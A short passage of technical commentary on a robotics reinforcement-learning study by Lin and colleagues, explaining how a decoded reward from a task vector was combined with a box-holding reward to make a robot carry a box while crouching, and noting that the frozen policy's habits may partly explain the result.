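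Lin and colleagues do use decoding in one place. To make the robot carry a box while also doing something it already knew, such as kneeling, they trained a small network that adjusts the task vector and rewarded it with

r = r_box + λ B(s)ᵀz_N

where z_N is the vector for the known behaviour and r_box is the reward for holding the box. When C is close to the identity, B(s)ᵀz_N is the decoded reward of z_N. They thus treated the decoded reward as a description of kneeling that would remain valid with a box in the robot's arms. Their robot did walk in a crouch while carrying one. The small network also received z_N as an input and acted through the frozen policy, so the crouch may have come partly from that policy's habits and only partly from the decoded reward.
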